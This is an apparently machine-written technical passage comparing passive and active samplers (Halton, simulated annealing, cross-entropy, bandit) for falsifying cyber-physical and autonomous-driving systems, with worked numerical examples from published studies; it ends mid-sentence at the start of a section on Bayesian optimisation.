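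The usual remedy is scrambling, which swaps the digits according to a fixed or random permutation, different for each base, before reversing them. In base 5, for example, it might replace the digits 1, 2, 3, 4 with 3, 1, 4, 2, so that the first four values become 3/5, 1/5, 4/5 and 2/5 instead of rising steadily. Each coordinate is still evenly spread, but two coordinates no longer rise in step. According to Weiß (2024), in *Scrambled Halton Subsequences and Inverse Star-Discrepancy*, Braaten and Weller discovered that scrambling can strongly reduce the star discrepancy of Halton sequences. Kirk and Lemieux instead insert irrational bases between the primes so that the bases grow more slowly, reaching about 19.5 and 20.1 in the 26th and 27th dimensions. They get better accuracy in numerical experiments, but have only conjectured that the new sequence eventually fills the space uniformly.

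Random scrambling also makes it possible to measure a falsification rate over repeated searches. An ordinary Halton sequence is the same every time, so ten searches test the same points, and either all of them find a violation or none do.

### Measured comparisons of Halton and uniform sampling

Few falsification studies have compared uniform random and Halton sampling. The cleanest comparison comes from *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a framework for testing driving software in simulation. A neural network drives a car along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The two parameters are the pedestrian's walking speed (2 to 10 metres per second) and the car's distance when the pedestrian starts walking (30 to 60 metres). *Paracosm* ran 100 simulations with each sampler.

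| | Uniform random | Halton |
|---|---|---|
| Largest empty box, as a share of the space | 9.2% | 4.1% |
| Simulations that ended in a collision | 7 | 10 |
| Fastest collision (metres per second) | 10.5 | 11.3 |

The first row gives the dispersion, the volume of the largest box that contains no test case, which measures coverage more directly than discrepancy does. Halton sampling clearly covered the space better. The difference in collisions could easily be due to chance, since uniform random sampling would find seven or fewer collisions in 100 simulations about one time in five if p were 10%.

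*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports a bigger difference. In 10,000 tries, Halton sampling found 287 synthetic road images that a car-detecting neural network misclassified, and uniform random sampling found 103. The parameter space had 14 dimensions, including the road background, the cars and their positions, and the image's brightness and contrast. The test is related to falsification but not the same, because it involved no driving and no simulation over time.

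Better coverage cannot easily explain a gap of that size. Evenly spread points should give a more accurate failure count that depends less on chance, but it should still be close to the random count. In 14 dimensions, however, 10,000 Halton points are far too few to cover the space evenly, and their pattern may have put more points in the region where the detector fails. The same paper reports that finding a counterexample took 92 seconds with Halton sampling and 30 seconds with uniform random sampling. Dreossi, Ghosh and their co-authors attribute the extra time to the additional tries that a more diverse set requires, but this is hard to reconcile with Halton sampling finding almost three times as many counterexamples in the same number of tries. These results do not show which sampler is better.

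Other claims for Halton sampling are not supported by measurements. An earlier paper, *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017), credits it with exposing isolated failures that uniform sampling would have trouble finding, but the paper's experiment used only Halton points. By the argument above, even spacing helps least when the failure region is small and isolated. In the study by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 1,000 points from a lattice, another evenly spaced sequence, did reveal one isolated mistake by an image classifier in an emergency braking system. The mistake did not affect the car, because the obstacle in that image was under 5 metres away and the system uses the classifier only for obstacles more than 30 metres away.

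### Violations in the corners

Many specifications fail most easily when inputs are at their limits. More throttle makes a car go faster and more brake makes it go slower, so the best chance of breaking the speed limit of 120 is full throttle and no brake. Even that run exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so there is very little room for less extreme inputs. *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method* (Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues, 2022) calls such extreme test cases corner points. It describes an earlier experiment in which the optimiser SNOBFIT was given the same score for every run that satisfied the specification, so the scores could not guide its search. SNOBFIT drifted towards extreme values, and did as well as or better than another optimiser, Nelder–Mead, that was given informative scores.

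Uniform random sampling rarely reaches a corner of the input space. At least six of the ten numbers in the speed-limit problem affect the first 20 seconds: four throttle values and two brake values. Suppose a violation requires each of the six to be within 10% of the correct extreme (minimum or maximum). Then p is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and finding a violation takes a million simulations on average. If the sampler set every input to its minimum or maximum at random, the chance would be 1 in 2⁶, and finding a violation would take 64 simulations on average.

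In ten dimensions, about 89% of uniform random points have at least one coordinate within 10% of an end of its range, but only about one in ten million has all ten coordinates that close to an end. Halton sampling gives similar proportions because it also spreads its points according to volume. Samplers that favour extreme inputs generate such points more often, and one of them did far better than uniform random sampling on Ernst and Fejlek's transmission specifications.

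Some violations are far from the corners of the search space. In the emergency braking study, Dreossi and colleagues started the car at 27 miles per hour, 45 metres from a stationary vehicle. With the vehicle in the middle of the road, the image classifier missed it, and the car crashed, with a robustness of −23.86. With the vehicle at the far edge of its range, the robustness was +9.09. A sampler that tried only the two ends of that range would have missed the crash.

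### Distributions that an engineer writes

Favouring extreme inputs is one way to build knowledge into a passive sampler. Scenic, a language for describing scenes with random variation, lets engineers build in much more. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. VerifAI draws test cases from it without using earlier results, so Dreossi and colleagues class these distributions as passive too.

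Their program for the accident in Tempe puts the self-driving car in its lane, a second car in the left-turn lane, and a third where it blocks the view between them, shifted sideways by at most half a metre. A fourth stands 5 to 8 metres behind the third. Cars scattered uniformly over a map would almost never line up like this. The engineers knew from the real accident that this arrangement was dangerous, so they wrote it into the distribution. Random draws from the program helped them work out how much advance warning the self-driving car would need from a "smart" intersection to avoid the crash reliably.

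A Scenic program can also state conditions that every scene must meet. According to VerifAI's documentation, the tool enforces them by rejection sampling, which redraws a scene until it meets every condition, up to 2,000 times by default. Rejected scenes take little time because they never reach the simulator. But if only one draw in 1,000 meets the conditions, the formula from the start of this section gives a 13.5% chance that all 2,000 fail. Scenic programs can leave some parameters to VerifAI's other samplers, so an engineer can fix the dangerous layout and let Halton sampling or an active sampler choose the rest.

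Both formulas still hold for a distribution like this, except that p is now the probability that a scene drawn from the program is a counterexample. A well-informed engineer can raise p from one in a million to one in ten, which reduces the average number of simulations needed to find a counterexample from a million to ten. The 3/n bound now applies only to scenes that the program can generate. After 1,000 runs without a violation, fewer than about 0.3% of the scenes it generates lead to one. A distribution that copies real traffic would make the bound more useful, but it would also make failures rare again, so finding one would take many more simulations.

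## Is simulated annealing passive or active?

Simulated annealing relies partly on chance, but it is an active sampler because the score of each simulation affects where it searches next. Uniform random sampling, Halton sampling and draws from a Scenic program are passive because they don't use simulation results to choose test cases. The paper that introduced VerifAI nevertheless lists simulated annealing as passive.

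The name comes from metalworking, where annealing means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly. According to the notes in moptipy, a Python optimisation library, several researchers developed the method independently, among them Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, who published it in *Science* in 1983. A falsification tool uses it as follows:

1. Pick a starting test case x, simulate it and compute its robustness f(x).
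2. Change x at random to get a nearby test case x′.
3. Simulate x′ and compute f(x′). If the result is negative, x′ is a counterexample and the search can stop.
4. If f(x′) is no higher than f(x), move to x′. If it is higher, move to x′ with probability exp(−(f(x′) − f(x)) / T), and otherwise stay at x. The number T is the temperature.
5. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

The documentation of PyBOP, another Python library, gives a common cooling rule, T = T₀ × α^k, where T₀ is the starting temperature, k is the number of steps so far, and α is a constant slightly below 1.

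### One decision, worked through

Suppose the speed limit is 120 and the car peaks at 115 in the current test case, so the robustness is 5. If the next proposal makes the car peak at 118, the robustness falls to 2 and the search moves to that test case. If the proposal instead makes the car peak at 112, the robustness rises to 8, which is 3 worse. At a temperature of 2, the probability of moving anyway is exp(−3/2), or about 22%. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.15, it moves to the worse test case, and if it draws 0.60, it stays.

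The same rise of 3 becomes less and less acceptable as the search cools. With T₀ = 10 and α = 0.99, the probabilities are:

| Steps so far | Temperature | Chance of accepting a rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 44% |
| 200 | 1.3 | 11% |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Accepting worse test cases lets the search escape a local minimum. If the only route out requires three consecutive rises of 3, and the sampler proposes exactly those steps, it accepts all three with probability exp(−9/T), which is 41% at a temperature of 10 and 1% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the algorithm becomes the simple hill climber that Ernst and Fejlek tested, which can still wander across a flat region.

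### The disagreement over the label

Step 4 makes the next test case depend on the score. In the example, if the simulation of x′ returns a robustness of 2, the sampler makes its next proposal near x′. If it returns 40 at a temperature of 2, the next proposal is almost certainly near x. Even with identical random draws, the next simulation would differ between the two cases, whereas a passive sampler would run the same one in both.

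Dreossi and colleagues define passive samplers as those that use no feedback from the simulation, and they include simulated annealing among them, along with uniform random sampling and Halton sequences. VerifAI's documentation lists simulated annealing as one of three active samplers, with cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. The two sources use "active" and "passive" in the same sense and differ only in how they classify simulated annealing.

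The documentation places VerifAI's samplers in the directory verifai/samplers, but a search did not find the annealing sampler's source code, so it is unconfirmed whether that sampler receives the score. The 2019 label may be a mistake, or it may describe an early version that ran without a score. Standard simulated annealing is active under VerifAI's own definition, so the documentation labels it correctly.

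A tool's simulated annealing sampler could still be passive. If every run gets the same score, the change in step 4 is always zero, so the sampler accepts every proposal and wanders at random. The same thing happens if the tool never passes the score to the sampler. If the sampler draws each proposal uniformly from the whole parameter space, its decision to move or stay does not affect the next proposal, so the result is uniform random sampling.

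The distinction matters in practice. The 3/n bound on the violating fraction does not apply to an annealing search, and 100 computers cannot divide a single search among them, although they can run 100 separate searches from different starting points.

### Setting the temperature and the step size

A suitable temperature depends on the units of the score. If an engineer multiplies the speed signal by ten, the rise of 3 becomes a rise of 30. At a temperature of 2, the chance of accepting it drops from 22% to about 3 in 10 million, and the search becomes a hill climber.

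Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid choosing a temperature in advance. They write the acceptance probability as exp(−β × change), where β is 1/T, and adjust β during the search to keep the numbers of accepted and rejected proposals about equal. They raise β to cool the search when the sampler accepts too many proposals, and lower it to reheat the search when the sampler accepts too few. Ordinary simulated annealing only cools, so their method, which they call Monte Carlo sampling, is a close relative. The adjustment also handles a change of units, since β shrinks until the sampler again accepts about half of its proposals. It doesn't fix the scale problem, which arises before the sampler gets the score.

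Step size also affects the acceptance rate. A tiny change to the throttle barely alters the run, so the score hardly changes and the sampler accepts nearly every proposal, but it needs many simulations to move far through the input space. A very large change makes the search more like uniform random sampling. Abbas and colleagues therefore adjust the step size along with β.

The sampler also has to keep its proposals inside the parameter space. If the maximum throttle is 100, a bell-shaped distribution around 98 would often propose values that are too high. A method called hit-and-run avoids this by picking a random direction, finding how far the sampler can move in that direction and its opposite before leaving the space, and choosing a point on that line, usually close to the current one. This works poorly when the space is very long and thin, since most directions leave it almost immediately.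 The tool then has to rescale the space or choose directions that follow its shape.

The patent application *System and Method for Feedback-Guided Test Generation for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Monte-Carlo* (Sankaranarayanan, Ivancic and colleagues, 2010) describes a method "based on simulated annealing" and applies it to a simple aircraft model. Three of the model's 19 parameters set the starting speed, flight angle and altitude, and the other 16 set the thrust and angle of attack over eight time intervals. The goal was to bring the aircraft close to a low altitude at a steep flight angle. The search took 25,000 steps, produced about 13,000 samples and came quite close to the target, but the application doesn't compare it with uniform random search.

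In the long run, this kind of search visits test cases in proportion to exp(−β × robustness). At a temperature of 2, it would visit a test case with robustness 2 about 20 times as often as one with robustness 8. But the number of steps this takes grows with the number of possible test cases, and seven control points with 100 throttle settings each give 10¹⁴ test cases. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about a search of 1,000 simulations, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the lowest score.

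### The early comparisons with uniform random sampling

Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced the method to falsification research in 2010, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*. Abbas and colleagues extended that work with new ways of scoring and a larger set of experiments. They ran 100 searches with each method on every specification. Each search stopped at its first counterexample or after 1,000 simulations.

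One of their models was the car with an automatic transmission. The throttle had seven control points over 30 seconds, and there was no braking. To violate the first specification, the car had to reach a speed of 120 and an engine speed of 4,500 rpm during the run, though not necessarily at the same time. The other model was a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that turns analogue signals into digital ones. Its specification required three internal values to stay between −1 and 1, and Abbas and colleagues tested it with three ranges for the input signal. The table shows how many of the 100 searches found a counterexample.

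| Model | Monte Carlo search | Uniform random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, specification 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, specification 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Transmission, specification 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Transmission, specification 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Transmission, specification 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

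Feedback helped most where violations were rare. The uniform random results for the modulator imply that about 0.17% of inputs violate the specification for the widest input range, 0.05% for the middle one and 0.001% for the narrowest, though the last estimate is based on a single success. The two methods performed similarly at 0.17%, but the one using feedback did much better at 0.001%.

The gain is clearest on the third transmission specification. Uniform random sampling found no violation in 100,000 simulations, so the violating fraction is probably below 0.003%. At that level, uniform sampling would need at least 23,000 simulations for an even chance of finding a counterexample, while the Monte Carlo search had an even chance with 1,000.

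Feedback hurt performance on the first two specifications. Uniform random sampling took about 3 seconds on average to find a violation of the first, while the Monte Carlo search took 11. At about 93 seconds per 1,000 simulations of this model, that is roughly 30 simulations for random sampling and 120 for the Monte Carlo search. Three of the Monte Carlo searches on the first specification used all 1,000 simulations without finding a violation. Abbas and colleagues think their search got stuck in local minima on easy problems.

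Abbas and colleagues also write that even when their Monte Carlo search failed to find a violation, it ended with lower robustness than uniform random sampling. This is true of the three hard transmission specifications. On the third, for example, its failed searches ended at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.96 for uniform random sampling. On the modulator, however, its failed searches ended with higher average robustness for all three input ranges (0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06). Searches stuck in local minima would produce this pattern, but the comparison is loose because the two methods failed in different numbers of searches.

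The usual remedy for a stuck search is to abandon the current test case and restart from a random one. Abbas and colleagues mention restarts but did not use them in these experiments. On the third specification, running two independent searches of 1,000 simulations would raise the chance of success from 51% to 76%. Splitting a budget of 1,000 simulations into two searches of 500 could help or hurt, depending on whether the failed searches were stuck or just slow.

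### A score for gears and modes

Abbas and colleagues ran further experiments on specifications that involve discrete modes, such as the state of a gearbox, where ordinary robustness tends to be flat. They replaced the robustness score with two numbers. The first counts the mode changes separating the run from a violation. The second is a distance within the current mode or, in the fuller version, to the conditions that trigger the next mode change. The sampler compares runs by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, with a separate β for each.

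They tested both versions on a navigation problem in which a vehicle moves across a grid and each cell has its own desired velocity. On the two hardest specifications, searches using the fuller score succeeded 63 and 38 times out of 100, those using the simpler score 68 and 47 times, and uniform random sampling 34 and 5 times. On the other three specifications, all the methods succeeded every time. The differences between the two scores are small enough to be due to chance, so the extra distance calculation showed no benefit.

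The transmission tests used only the simpler score. One specification ruled out visiting all three states of the gear-selection logic (steady, shifting up and shifting down) while the car was travelling faster than 79. The Monte Carlo search found violations in 93 searches and uniform random sampling in 86. On another specification the numbers were 94 and 55, and on a third neither method found a violation.

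Abbas and colleagues recommend uniform random sampling early in a design, when errors are plentiful, and Monte Carlo search once the easily found errors are gone. Their results support this order, but an engineer cannot know beforehand how rare the remaining violations are. A short uniform random search gives a first estimate of their rarity, and annealing can start from its best test case.

### Simulated annealing in current tools

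Simulated annealing is still in use. Khandait and colleagues report that ATheNA, a Matlab tool in the 2026 competition, searches with it for up to 1,500 iterations. ATheNA minimises a weighted average of ordinary robustness and a score its developers write by hand for each specification, so its results do not show how well annealing works alone. Ψ-TaLiRo includes dual annealing (DA), a variant that adds local searches, but its competition entries use methods based on statistical models of the robustness instead.

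## How do cross-entropy and bandit samplers learn from earlier simulations?

Cross-entropy and bandit samplers record which parts of the parameter space have given good results so far, and take most of their later test cases from those parts. Simulated annealing, by comparison, keeps one current test case and usually looks for the next one nearby.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method represents its current guess about where violations lie as a probability distribution over test cases. It grew out of work on estimating the probability of rare events. According to de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2003), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, each round has two phases: draw a random sample, then use it to update the distribution so that the next sample is better. A falsification tool can do this as follows:

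1. Draw a group of test cases, say 100, from the current distribution.
2. Simulate them all and compute their robustness, stopping if any run is a counterexample.
3. Keep the runs with the lowest robustness, say the best ten. These are the elite.
4. Refit the distribution to the elite and return to step 1.

Suppose a cross-entropy sampler varies only a car's cruising speed, starting from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 3. It simulates ten speeds, and the three runs with the lowest robustness have speeds of 17.0, 18.2 and 19.6. These have a mean of 18.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The sampler draws the next group from a bell-shaped distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so about two thirds of the new speeds will be between 17.2 and 19.3.

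Three runs are thin evidence for narrowing a search that much. Many versions therefore move only part of the way, by the formula in *Stochastic optimization*:

new value = α × refitted value + (1 − α) × old value

With α = 0.7, the mean moves to 17.3 and the standard deviation to 1.6. CMA-ES is similar but also learns which directions to stretch the distribution in.

The cross-entropy method can learn before it has found any violations, because it refits its distribution to the best ten of every 100 runs, whether or not any of them violates the specification. Suppose violations fill a millionth of the parameter space, and each refit reproduces exactly the region that the best tenth of the runs came from. After one round the distribution covers the best tenth of the space, after two the best hundredth, and in the sixth round one draw in ten is a counterexample. That takes about 600 simulations,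 whereas uniform random sampling needs about a million. Real searches do much worse, since a refitted bell curve rarely matches the shape of the region, and the best runs may be far from any violation.

Step 3 uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every robustness value by ten leaves the elite unchanged, whereas it can make simulated annealing behave like hill climbing. The scale problem remains, because it distorts the order before the sampler gets the scores. Flat regions also remain a problem, because if all 100 runs score the same, the choice of elite is arbitrary and the refit follows noise.

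### What the refit minimises

The best distribution for finding violations, g, would put all its probability on counterexamples. Writing down g requires already knowing where the violations are, so the cross-entropy method looks for the closest match within a simple family, such as bell curves. It measures the mismatch between g and a candidate q by the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q(x) over test cases x drawn from g. The cross-entropy is large when q gives low probability to test cases that are common under g.

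The method treats the elite runs as draws from g, so it refits q by minimising the average of −ln q(x) over them. This makes the elite test cases as probable as possible under q. If q is a bell curve, the best fit has the mean and standard deviation of the elite test cases.

If a parameter's range is divided into five equal buckets, q is a list of five probabilities. When k_j of the k elite runs fall in bucket j, the best choice is p_j = k_j / k. With ten elite runs split 1, 0, 0, 3 and 6, the probabilities become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.61 for equal probabilities to 0.90. The two zeros are a problem because the sampler would never visit those buckets again. With α = 0.7, the probabilities are 0.13, 0.06, 0.06, 0.27 and 0.48, so every bucket keeps some chance of being sampled.

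### The first use in falsification

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, applied the method to temporal logic specifications, with robustness as the score. They considered several ways to represent a distribution over whole test cases, ranging from dividing the input space into cells, each with its own probability, to using a factored distribution, which is a product of smaller factors. A graphical model, a diagram of which inputs depend directly on which others, determines the factors.

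A more detailed distribution needs more data. With ten inputs and ten buckets for each, there are ten billion cells, and 1,500 simulations would reach almost none of them. A distribution that treats the inputs as independent needs only 100 probabilities. If the inputs are successive control points and each depends only on the one before it, the distribution needs 910 probabilities and can express a pattern such as "full throttle, then none".

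Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos compared the cross-entropy method with other optimisers in S-TaLiRo on benchmark systems and found that it could discover violations faster and more consistently. Both had helped build S-TaLiRo and develop the Monte Carlo search for falsification, so they had little obvious reason to make the other optimisers look bad. But people who propose a method also tend to know best how to tune it, which may have favoured the cross-entropy method.

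### VerifAI's buckets

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler uses the independent version. It splits each parameter's range into N equally spaced buckets (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*). To build a test case, it picks one bucket for each parameter according to that parameter's probabilities, then picks a random value inside the bucket.

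Dreossi and colleagues write that the sampler updates its distribution by minimising cross-entropy, but neither paper gives the formula, and VerifAI's documentation refers readers to the code for details. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the probabilities change before the first counterexample. There are two plausible designs, and they behave very differently:

- If the sampler learns from the lowest-scoring runs, near misses guide it towards the first violation.
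- If it learns only from counterexamples, its probabilities stay as they were until it finds one. Starting from equal probabilities, it is simply uniform random sampling up to that point.

Viswanadha and colleagues present their bandit sampler, which rewards only counterexamples, as a more robust version of the cross-entropy sampler. This suggests the second design but doesn't prove it. Under that design, feedback would show no benefit in a comparison that stops at the first counterexample, but could show a large benefit in one that counts all the counterexamples in 1,000 simulations.

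This design can learn quickly. If five buckets start with probability 0.2 each, and every counterexample moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards its own bucket, then one counterexample in the fourth bucket raises that bucket to 0.28 and lowers the others to 0.18. After ten in a row, the fourth bucket has probability 0.72.

Learning the right buckets raises the success rate only up to a limit, because the sampler draws uniformly within each bucket. In the speed-limit example, six inputs must each lie within 10% of the correct extreme, which happens on average once in a million draws under uniform random sampling. With five buckets per input, each bucket covers 20% of the range, so a sampler that has learned the right bucket for all six inputs still has only a 50% chance of landing close enough on each, and succeeds on average once in 64 draws. More buckets would raise this limit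 but leave fewer simulations to learn from in each.

An engineer can also choose the starting probabilities. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. They point out that an engineer can encode a suspicion about where failures lie in a Scenic program, and the cross-entropy sampler can start from that distribution instead of equal probabilities. If this raises the probability of the right bucket from 0.2 to 0.5 for each of three parameters, the sampler hits the right combination about 16 times as often from the first simulation. If the suspicion is wrong, the sampler needs more simulations.

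Finding a first failure was easy in that study, since the system broke its specification in 45% of more than 4,000 random runs. Fremont and colleagues saw another use for the sampler in retraining a network, which requires many examples of a rare failure. Without the sampler, an engineer would have to write a new Scenic program that concentrates on that failure. The cross-entropy sampler can start from the general program and automatically converge on a distribution concentrated on the failure.

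### When a violation needs a combination of values

A sampler that keeps separate buckets for each parameter cannot record that two values are dangerous only together. For example, two cars approach a crossing at right angles and at the same speed. Each starts in one of five distance bands, and they collide only if both start in the same band. Five of the 25 combinations lead to a collision, so each uniform random sample has a 20% chance of producing one.

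Each band of the first car leads to a collision in one run out of five, as does each band of the second car, so no band is more dangerous than any other on its own. Even after thousands of evenly spread collisions, a sampler that fits each car's bands separately would give every band a probability of 0.2 and still collide only 20% of the time. A sampler with one probability for each of the 25 combinations would put 0.2 on each of the five dangerous ones and collide every time.

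The early collisions won't be evenly spread. Suppose several come from band 3 by luck, and the refit raises band 3 to 0.6 for both cars and lowers the other bands to 0.1. The table shows what happens if the sampler then refits fully to its collisions.

| Probability of band 3, for each car | Runs that collide | Collisions with both cars in band 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 90% |
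| 0.9 | 81% | 99.7% |

The share of runs that fail has quadrupled, but nearly all the failures are now of one kind, and the search rarely finds the other four kinds of collision. Dreossi and colleagues describe this tendency as a strength, writing that active samplers can efficiently generate similar counterexamples while passive samplers suit the search for diverse sets. But an engineer who wants to know all the ways a car can crash would see it as a defect.

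A sampler that learns from near misses can steer away from the only violation. Suppose the cars collide only when both start in the farthest band, where a parked van hides them from each other, while the closest near misses happen when both start nearby. The dangerous combination has a 4% chance in each random run, so a first round of 30 runs misses it about 29% of the time. When that happens, the elite contains only cars that start nearby. With α = 0.7, the probability of the farthest band then falls from 0.2 to 0.06 for each car, and the probability of the combination falls from 4% to 0.36%. The average number of simulations needed to find a collision rises from 25 to about 280, and to about 3,100 after a second round like the first.

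A sampler with one probability per combination would also make the dangerous combination less likely, but only from 4% to 1.2%, because the loss applies once instead of once per parameter. Gains also multiply across parameters when every parameter's update favors the violation, so separate buckets suit violations in a corner of the space, such as flooring the accelerator throughout.

In the aircraft study, time of day and cloud cover interacted. At 8 a.m., the taxiing system did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did much worse under a clear sky. Fremont and colleagues traced the afternoon problem to the aircraft's own shadow, which caused network errors on clear days. A sampler with separate buckets for time and sky that weighted both times and both skies equally would run half its simulations on the two milder combinations.

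### The bandit sampler

VerifAI gained a sampler that tries to avoid locking on to early results. The documentation page VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* gives its purpose as reducing sensitivity to the results of the first samples. It treats the buckets of each parameter as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, whereas the bandit algorithm of Zhang and colleagues chooses between the parts of a formula. The score for a bucket is

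Q = observed reward + √((2/T) ln t)

where t is the number of simulations so far and T is the number of those that used the bucket. The reward measures how often the bucket has led to counterexamples. As in the bandit algorithm for formulas, the square root is a bonus for options that have had few tries.

For a parameter space with d dimensions and N buckets in each, the algorithm of Viswanadha and colleagues keeps a table of d × N values of T and tables of the same size that count counterexamples. It works as follows:

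1. Try every bucket once, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Each simulation uses one bucket in every dimension, so N simulations are enough.
2. In each dimension, compute Q for all the buckets and take the one with the highest value, breaking ties at random. Early on, many buckets have exactly the same Q, and a fixed rule for ties would favour some of them.
3. Draw a value uniformly inside each chosen bucket, and simulate the resulting test case.
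4. Add one to T for the buckets used. If the run is a counterexample, add one to their counts as well, and return to step 2.

For example, after 20 simulations the sampler may have tried bucket A of one parameter ten times and found three counterexamples, which gives a reward of 0.3. It may have tried bucket B of the same parameter twice and found none.

| Bucket | Times tried | Reward | Bonus | Q |
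|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The sampler picks bucket B, although B has never produced a counterexample. If B still produces none and these are the only two choices, the sampler tries it four times in a row before its Q drops below bucket A's. A cross-entropy sampler with the same history would usually pick bucket A, because it chooses buckets in proportion to past success and adds no bonus for uncertainty.

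Before the first counterexample, Q depends only on T because near misses earn no reward. The sampler therefore always picks one of the least-used buckets, which makes it effectively passive. With five buckets, every group of five simulations uses each bucket of each parameter exactly once. These draws are more evenly spread than uniform random ones, which by the argument given for Halton sampling can at best halve the average wait for the first counterexample. With a single specification, the bandit sampler can thus learn where more violations are once it has found one, but it does not use the robustness of safe runs to find the first.

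The bandit sampler also doesn't learn which combinations of bands cause collisions. If it tries band 1 for the first car while the second car is in band 3, no collision follows, and it records an unsuccessful try for band 1. The bonus will bring it back to band 1 later, possibly when the second car is also in band 1, but the table doesn't make that pairing more likely.

### Two slips in the published algorithm

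Viswanadha and colleagues write that the algorithm samples the arm that minimises Q, but their sampling step takes the maximum. They must have intended the maximum, because a bucket has a low Q when the sampler has tried it often with little success. A sampler that minimised Q would keep returning to the least promising buckets.

The other slip has larger consequences. Their text defines the reward as the proportion of counterexamples found in a bucket, but the algorithm adds up counts and never divides them. In the example above, this would make bucket A's reward 3 instead of 0.3. Its Q would then be 3.77 against 1.73 for bucket B, so the sampler would choose bucket A. Bucket B could not catch up until √(ln t) exceeded 3, which takes more than 8,000 simulations. A few early successes would therefore outweigh the bonus for the rest of any normal search, and the sampler would lock on to early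 results as the cross-entropy sampler does.

"Proportion" could mean the share of the bucket's own simulations that failed, as in the example, or the share of all counterexamples that came from the bucket. The usual bandit formula uses the average reward per try, which corresponds to the first meaning. A researcher who reimplements the sampler from the paper has to choose one, so two careful implementations could behave quite differently.

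### Ranking several specifications

Engineers usually have several specifications for one system, and some matter more than others. For example, avoiding a collision is more important than staying in the lane. If engineers join the specifications with "and", the search may keep finding violations of the one that is easiest to break. To deal with this, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, usually target the most promising part of the combined specification and sometimes a random part, but they don't rank the parts by importance.

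The bandit sampler uses a rulebook, an idea Viswanadha and colleagues take from Censi and colleagues. A rulebook is a diagram with one node per specification and arrows from more important specifications to less important ones, with no loops. Some pairs may be unranked. An example monitor in VerifAI's documentation requires a car to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other vehicles, numbered 0 to 4. Its rulebook ranks vehicle 0 above vehicle 2, vehicle 1 above vehicle 3, and vehicles 2 and 3 above vehicle 4, but doesn't rank vehicles 0 and 1 against each other.

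The monitor returns one robustness value per specification. Run x outranks run y if, for every specification on which y scored lower, x scored lower on a more important one. This ranking compares scores only within the same specification, so it never compares metres with revolutions per minute.

For its rewards, the sampler reduces each run to a list of yes/no verdicts, one per specification, and keeps separate counts for each list that no other list outranks. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian ranks above two lesser violations, coming too close to another car and leaving the lane, and that these two have no ranking between them. Five runs might go as follows:

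| Run | What it violates | Effect on the sampler's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane | Enters the record |
| 2 | Distance | Enters alongside run 1, since neither outranks the other |
| 3 | Distance and lane | Replaces both |
| 4 | Pedestrian | Replaces run 3 |
| 5 | Lane | Earns no reward |

The reward of a bucket is the sum of its counts over the lists still in the record. When run 4 replaces run 3, the sampler deletes the counts that belonged to run 3, but T stays the same. A bucket that had earned a reward of 0.3 from distance and lane violations in ten tries drops from a Q of 1.07 to 0.77, and the search turns towards the buckets that produced the pedestrian collision. (Read literally, the published definition also makes every run outrank itself, so the deletion has to apply only to other lists.)

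The rulebook determines how many lists the sampler can keep at once. If it ranks all the specifications from first to last, only one list remains, because one of any two different lists always outranks the other. If it ranks none of them, a list outranks another only by containing all of its violations and more. With five specifications, the sampler can then keep up to ten lists, which splits its search among more kinds of failure.

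With several specifications, the sampler can get partial credit, which a single specification doesn't allow. A run that breaks one specification out of five earns a reward, and the buckets that led to it are a natural place to look for a run that breaks two. Viswanadha and colleagues found scenes in their experiments that broke all five at once. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) also describes using the sampler this way, to search for traffic scenes that do badly on several measures in order of priority.

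The drawback is that the sampler stops steering toward less important failures as soon as it finds a more important one. The error table still lists every counterexample, so an engineer can study the lane violations found before run 4, but the sampler will find later ones only by chance.

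## How does Bayesian optimisation choose the next simulation?

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of all earlier simulations and uses it to choose the next test case. The model predicts the robustness at every point of the parameter space and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Unlike the cross-entropy method, Bayesian optimisation uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. It also uses the distances between test cases.

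Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, give the procedure for falsification:

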